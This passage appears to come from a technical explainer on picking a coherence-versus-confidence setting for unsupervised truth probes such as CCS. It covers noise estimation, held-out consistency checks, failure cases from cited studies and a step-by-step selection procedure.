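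*Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* (2018) supports estimating noise from repeated measurements, and *Regularising linear inverse problems under unknown non-Gaussian white noise allowing repeated measurements* (2020) gives a formula based on the sample variance. If the user reports the average answer over n paraphrases with independent noise, the noise level is the sample variance divided by n. Averaging over four paraphrases lowers the floor from 0.02 to 0.005.

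The noise also depends on the model's confidence. If the score before the sigmoid varies across rewordings with a standard deviation of 0.4, the probability has a standard deviation of about 0.1 when it is near 0.5 but only 0.036 when it is near 0.9. The noise floor is 0.02 in the first case and 0.0026 in the second, so the user should measure the floor at several points on the frontier.

A cap on every pair has to be looser than a cap on the average. If the noise is normally distributed, 32% of perfectly coherent pairs would exceed 0.02, and about 5% would exceed 0.08.

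Paraphrasing cannot detect an error that all wordings share. In the stuck-negation example, the model gives the negation a probability of 0.5 however the user phrases it. If the statement's probability is equally stable, the measured noise is zero, and a cap of zero forces the model to answer 50%. A looser cap may give better answers, so the noise level is best treated as a minimum for the cap.

Researchers often set the tolerance by hand. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) counted a violation only if it was at least as serious as assigning probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to a statement and its negation. The squared incoherence of that pair is 0.01, half the noise floor in the example.

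### The bend in the curve

The L-curve method does not require an estimate of the noise. The user plots one loss against the other and picks the point at the sharpest bend, assuming that beyond it a small reduction in one loss comes with a large increase in the other.

On ordinary axes, however, the position of the bend depends on the units. For the inseparable pair, the curve consists of the points (p², (1 − 2p)²), and shrinking the incoherence axis moves its sharpest bend.

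| Scale of the incoherence axis | p at the bend | Incoherence at the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.0035 |
| Halved | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Quartered, so both axes have the same range | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A change in how the user draws the graph thus raises the chosen incoherence about 72-fold.

The L-curve is usually drawn on logarithmic axes, so rescaling either loss shifts the curve without changing its shape. But the bend can still move if the user measures incoherence as |p⁺ + p⁻ − 1| instead of its square, and a perfectly coherent point can't be plotted because its incoherence is zero, which has no logarithm.

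Another version picks the point farthest from the straight line between the two ends of the curve. Rescaling an axis does not affect this choice, but the length of the sweep does. The rule gives p = 0.25 on the full curve and p = 0.375 if the sweep stops at an incoherence of 0.25. In the stuck-negation example, the frontier bulges away from the origin, so it has no suitable bend.

A theorem called the Bakushinskii veto gives a more general reason for caution. As *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* summarizes it, a deterministic method can solve an inverse problem only if the user knows the noise level. Rules such as the L-curve can still work under extra assumptions about the noise. The theorem does not cover coherence training, but a curve drawn from the two losses probably can't show how much of the incoherence is noise either.

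### Planted questions with known probabilities

Users can also add questions whose correct probabilities they know by construction. A fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5, and a random draw from nine red balls and one blue ball is red with probability 0.9. A model that assigns 0.9 to heads is falsely confident. Users then choose the most decisive point on the frontier that keeps the error on these questions within a tolerance.

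The questions need to cover a range of probabilities, because coin flips alone would favour a model that always answers 50%. With one coin and one urn, that model has an average squared error of 0.08 relative to the known probabilities. A model that is certain of heads and certain of red has an error of 0.13, and a model that gives the correct probability for both has an error of zero.

Using planted questions, such as coin flips, to choose an operating point assumes that the model treats them like real ones. It may instead recognize a coin flip from its wording and answer 50%, while remaining overconfident about an ambiguous legal question. Good answers to planted questions are therefore only weak evidence that the model's confidence is right elsewhere, though false confidence on them is a clear warning. No published study appears to have used coin flips to choose an operating point.

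### Checks held out of training

A developer can train on one kind of consistency and test on another. For example, they might train on negations and test whether P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(A and B). Once a tighter cap reduces incoherence only on negations, the developer has no reason to tighten it further.

The choice of check matters because a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks Paleka and colleagues used, including negation and paraphrase. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5. It also fails a longer version of that check and a check that splits "A or B" into "A" and "B but not A".

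These three checks were also among the most informative about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues measured the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error across a range of language-model forecasters on two sets of questions. With one of the two measures of inconsistency, the correlation was at least 0.67 on both sets for all three checks. The check for "and" was the only other one to reach 0.67 on both sets. For negation, the correlation was 0.67 on one set and −0.13 on the other.

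Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. The most consistent version of a single model may therefore not be its most accurate. When they adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one or two checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but neither consistency on other checks nor accuracy reliably improved. Held-out checks can therefore show when training has overfitted to one rule, but passing them does not show that the answers are true.

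### Agreement across seeds and prompts

Another rule is to train several probes at each cap, using different random seeds and prompts, and choose the cap at which their answers agree most. This relies on the assumption that training finds truth more consistently than other features. The user compares yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities, because probes that always answer 50% would agree perfectly. Some probes may have "true" and "false" swapped, so when two probes disagree on more than half the questions, the user reverses one probe's answers before measuring agreement.

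Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, then trained 50 CCS probes on activations from the language model Chinchilla-70B. Many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word, but others did not, so comparing seeds would have exposed the problem.

Another experiment added the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, also chosen at random. The probes no longer split between seeds, but they predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A user who relied on agreement between seeds would have accepted these probes.

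Average agreement between probes can also be misleading. If half the probes follow one feature and half follow an unrelated one, two randomly chosen probes agree on about 75% of questions. Comparing each pair of probes separately reveals the two groups.

Accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the seed. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues found that accuracy improved when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally, and they saw no principled way to choose between prompts without labels. However, CCS was less sensitive to the prompt than calibrated zero-shot prompting in tests by Burns and colleagues. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot prompting.

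### Easier tasks with labels

If labels exist for an easier version of the task, the user can find the cap that gives the best accuracy there and apply it to the harder task. Selecting by source accuracy has worked in domain adaptation, which offers some support for this approach, but in the medical study, performance on labelled data did not consistently predict accuracy on new data. The rank correlation between error on the labelled data and accuracy on the new data, with the sign adjusted so that higher is better, averaged 0.68 in one transfer and 0.07 in another.

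A cap on average incoherence may also need adjusting, because harder tasks probably contain more unclear pairs. One solution is to cap the incoherence of each pair instead of the average. Another is to express the cap as a multiple of the noise level and reuse that multiple on the harder task. If the best cap on the easy task was 1.5 times the noise there, and the noise on the hard task is 0.02, the new cap is 0.03. This would still need testing.

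The easy task may be more useful for rejecting settings than for choosing one. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* found that models with low accuracy on the labelled data also did badly on the new data, but that high accuracy on the labelled data did not guarantee good results on the new data.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested transfer more directly, by training the probe itself on an easier task, labelled comparisons of numbers, and then using it to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random safe sequence scores higher than a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model, where CCS trained on balanced data reached 0.75. How well a probe transfers from an easy task may therefore depend on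 the size of the model as well as on the task.

### A few labels

A few labels for the real task can help a lot, though the method is then no longer label-free. A small random sample of labels is often not enough to compare similar models. In the medical study, choosing the model with the best accuracy on five labelled brain scans, or on 1% of the data for other scans, gave an average accuracy of 74.8%, which was worse than the best label-free rule in each transfer. With 25 brain scans, or 5% of the data, the average rose to 79.5%.

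Labels are more informative on questions where the candidate models disagree. Suppose one model is five percentage points more accurate than another, and they give different yes-or-no answers to 10% of questions. The better model is right on 75% of those. With labels for 25 randomly chosen questions, the user picks the better model about 78% of the time, because the models are likely to disagree on only two or three of them. If all 25 labels are for questions where the models disagree, the user picks the better model 99.7% of the time.

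Using uncertainty to choose which questions to label can also help. In their ICM experiments, Mahbub and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the four questions to label for each country. For Nigeria, test accuracy was 70% when they chose the questions on which ICM was least confident, 42% when they chose at random, and 37% with a standard active-learning method.

Labels also settle which of CCS's two groups of answers means "true", which CCS leaves open at every point on the frontier. If a probe separates the groups with 80% accuracy, a majority vote over five randomly chosen labeled examples gives the right assignment 94% of the time. Burns and colleagues avoided the question in their tests by reporting accuracy for whichever assignment scored higher. They also suggest that conjunctions could settle it without labels. "A and B" can be true only when both parts are true, so the group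 with a larger share of conjunctions is more likely to be the false one.

### When another feature fits the losses

All these rules assume that at least one point on the frontier gives true answers, but there may be no such point. The earlier proof by Farquhar and colleagues applies to any yes-or-no feature of the questions. They also prove a version for imperfect probes, using their symmetric confidence loss. Changing both of a probe's probabilities from p to 1 − p, on any set of questions, leaves both losses the same. For example, changing the output (0.8, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.7) turns a "yes" into a "no", but the coherence loss is still 0.01 and the confidence loss is still 0.04.

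Every point on the frontier could therefore represent many different sets of answers. The proofs show only that such probes exist as functions, not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. Whether training finds them depends on how prominent each feature is in the activations.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested this on more realistic data, with methods including direct prompting, prompting with examples the model had labelled itself, CCS, PCA and probes trained on an easier task. In one experiment, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than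 five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

Another experiment used prompts about whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except ensembles of PCA probes produced answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompts were about leaning, the answers matched leaning, as intended. Ensembles and combinations with labelled easy tasks helped only sometimes.

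Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to fix the problem before training the probe. They grouped contrast pairs by the average activation of their two members and subtracted the "Yes" and "No" means within each group, which removes differences between the groups. On reviews with random words added, this raised accuracy from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for PCA, but it made no appreciable difference in the professor experiment. Changing the data or the activations can evidently fix problems that rebalancing the losses cannot, but whether it works depends on the kind of distraction.

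### Unbalanced training sets

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains why subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations makes CCS perform worse if "Yes" is usually the right answer. Most "Yes" texts are then true, so subtracting their average activation removes part of the signal for truth.

For example, suppose true statements score 1 along the truth direction and false ones score −1, and "Yes" is correct for 90% of questions. The averages are 0.8 for "Yes" texts and −0.8 for "No" texts. Subtracting these averages shrinks the gap between the two versions from 2 to 0.4 on the questions where "Yes" is correct, and increases it to 3.6 on the rest. A little noise can then reverse the answer to most questions. If "Yes" is always correct, the average gap along the truth direction is zero after subtraction.

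In experiments with CCS, performance fell considerably once the class split reached 20/80 on film reviews and 10/90 on RTE, a data set about whether one text implies another. A user without labels would not know the split.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* found a less regular pattern. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when trained only on correct maths solutions, as expected, but training only on incorrect ones did not make them worse. In the tests with computer commands, where 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons, which did not use those examples, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75.

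### Questions with no right answer

To test for overconfidence, the same researchers mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method should give very high or very low scores to the maths solutions and intermediate scores to the political claims. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8 on Llama 3.1 70B, but all were overconfident about the political claims.

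The measure was relative confidence. Write G for the scores on maths, P for the scores on political claims, and μ for the average of each group. Relative confidence is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

This measure is 50% if the two groups have identical distributions and approaches 100% if the political claims all score near the maths average. Every unsupervised method and every method trained on easier tasks stayed below 60%. If the two averages are equal, a result below 60% means the scores on political claims were at least 82% as spread out as those on maths.

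A supervised probe did much better when its training included correct labels for maths and a target of 0.5 for political claims. So the activations contained the information needed to distinguish the two kinds of question, but the unsupervised methods did not use it well.

Making every answer less confident would not fix this. If a tighter cap halves all the scores before the sigmoid, all the variances and the squared difference fall by a factor of four, so relative confidence stays the same. The political answers and the answers to maths problems both become less extreme. A different operating point helps only if it leads training to a direction that treats the two groups differently.

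### What a better operating point can repair

The table separates problems of balance from problems that exist at every balance.

| Problem | Can another point on the frontier repair it? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are too hesitant or too confident overall | Yes | Rescaling the scores |
| Training fits accidents of wording | Yes, with a looser cap | Averaging over paraphrases |
| Truth and another feature lie at different points on the frontier | Yes, but the user has to recognize which is truth | A few labels |
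| Another feature has equal or lower losses throughout | No | Removing the feature, or labels |
| Subtracting averages has weakened the signal for truth | No | Balanced data or a different normalization |
| The model is as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones | Not by changing confidence overall | Examples of unanswerable questions |
| "True" and "false" are swapped | No | A few labels, or conjunctions |

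### A procedure

1. Before choosing a cap, add a random distraction to a copy of the data and train on it. If the answers follow the distraction, change the data, the activations or the method.
2. Trace the frontier with several caps, seeds and prompts. Look for groups of probes that disagree.
3. Measure the noise from paraphrasing at each point, and discard caps below it.
4. Discard points that are falsely confident on planted questions.
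5. Compare the remaining points on checks held out of training, especially those with conditional probabilities. Do not tighten the cap beyond the level where these checks stop improving.
6. If labels for an easier task are available, reject any setting that does badly on it.
7. Label about 25 questions on which the remaining candidates disagree, and a few random ones to confirm which answers mean "true". If this is impossible, average the candidates' answers and report how much they differ.
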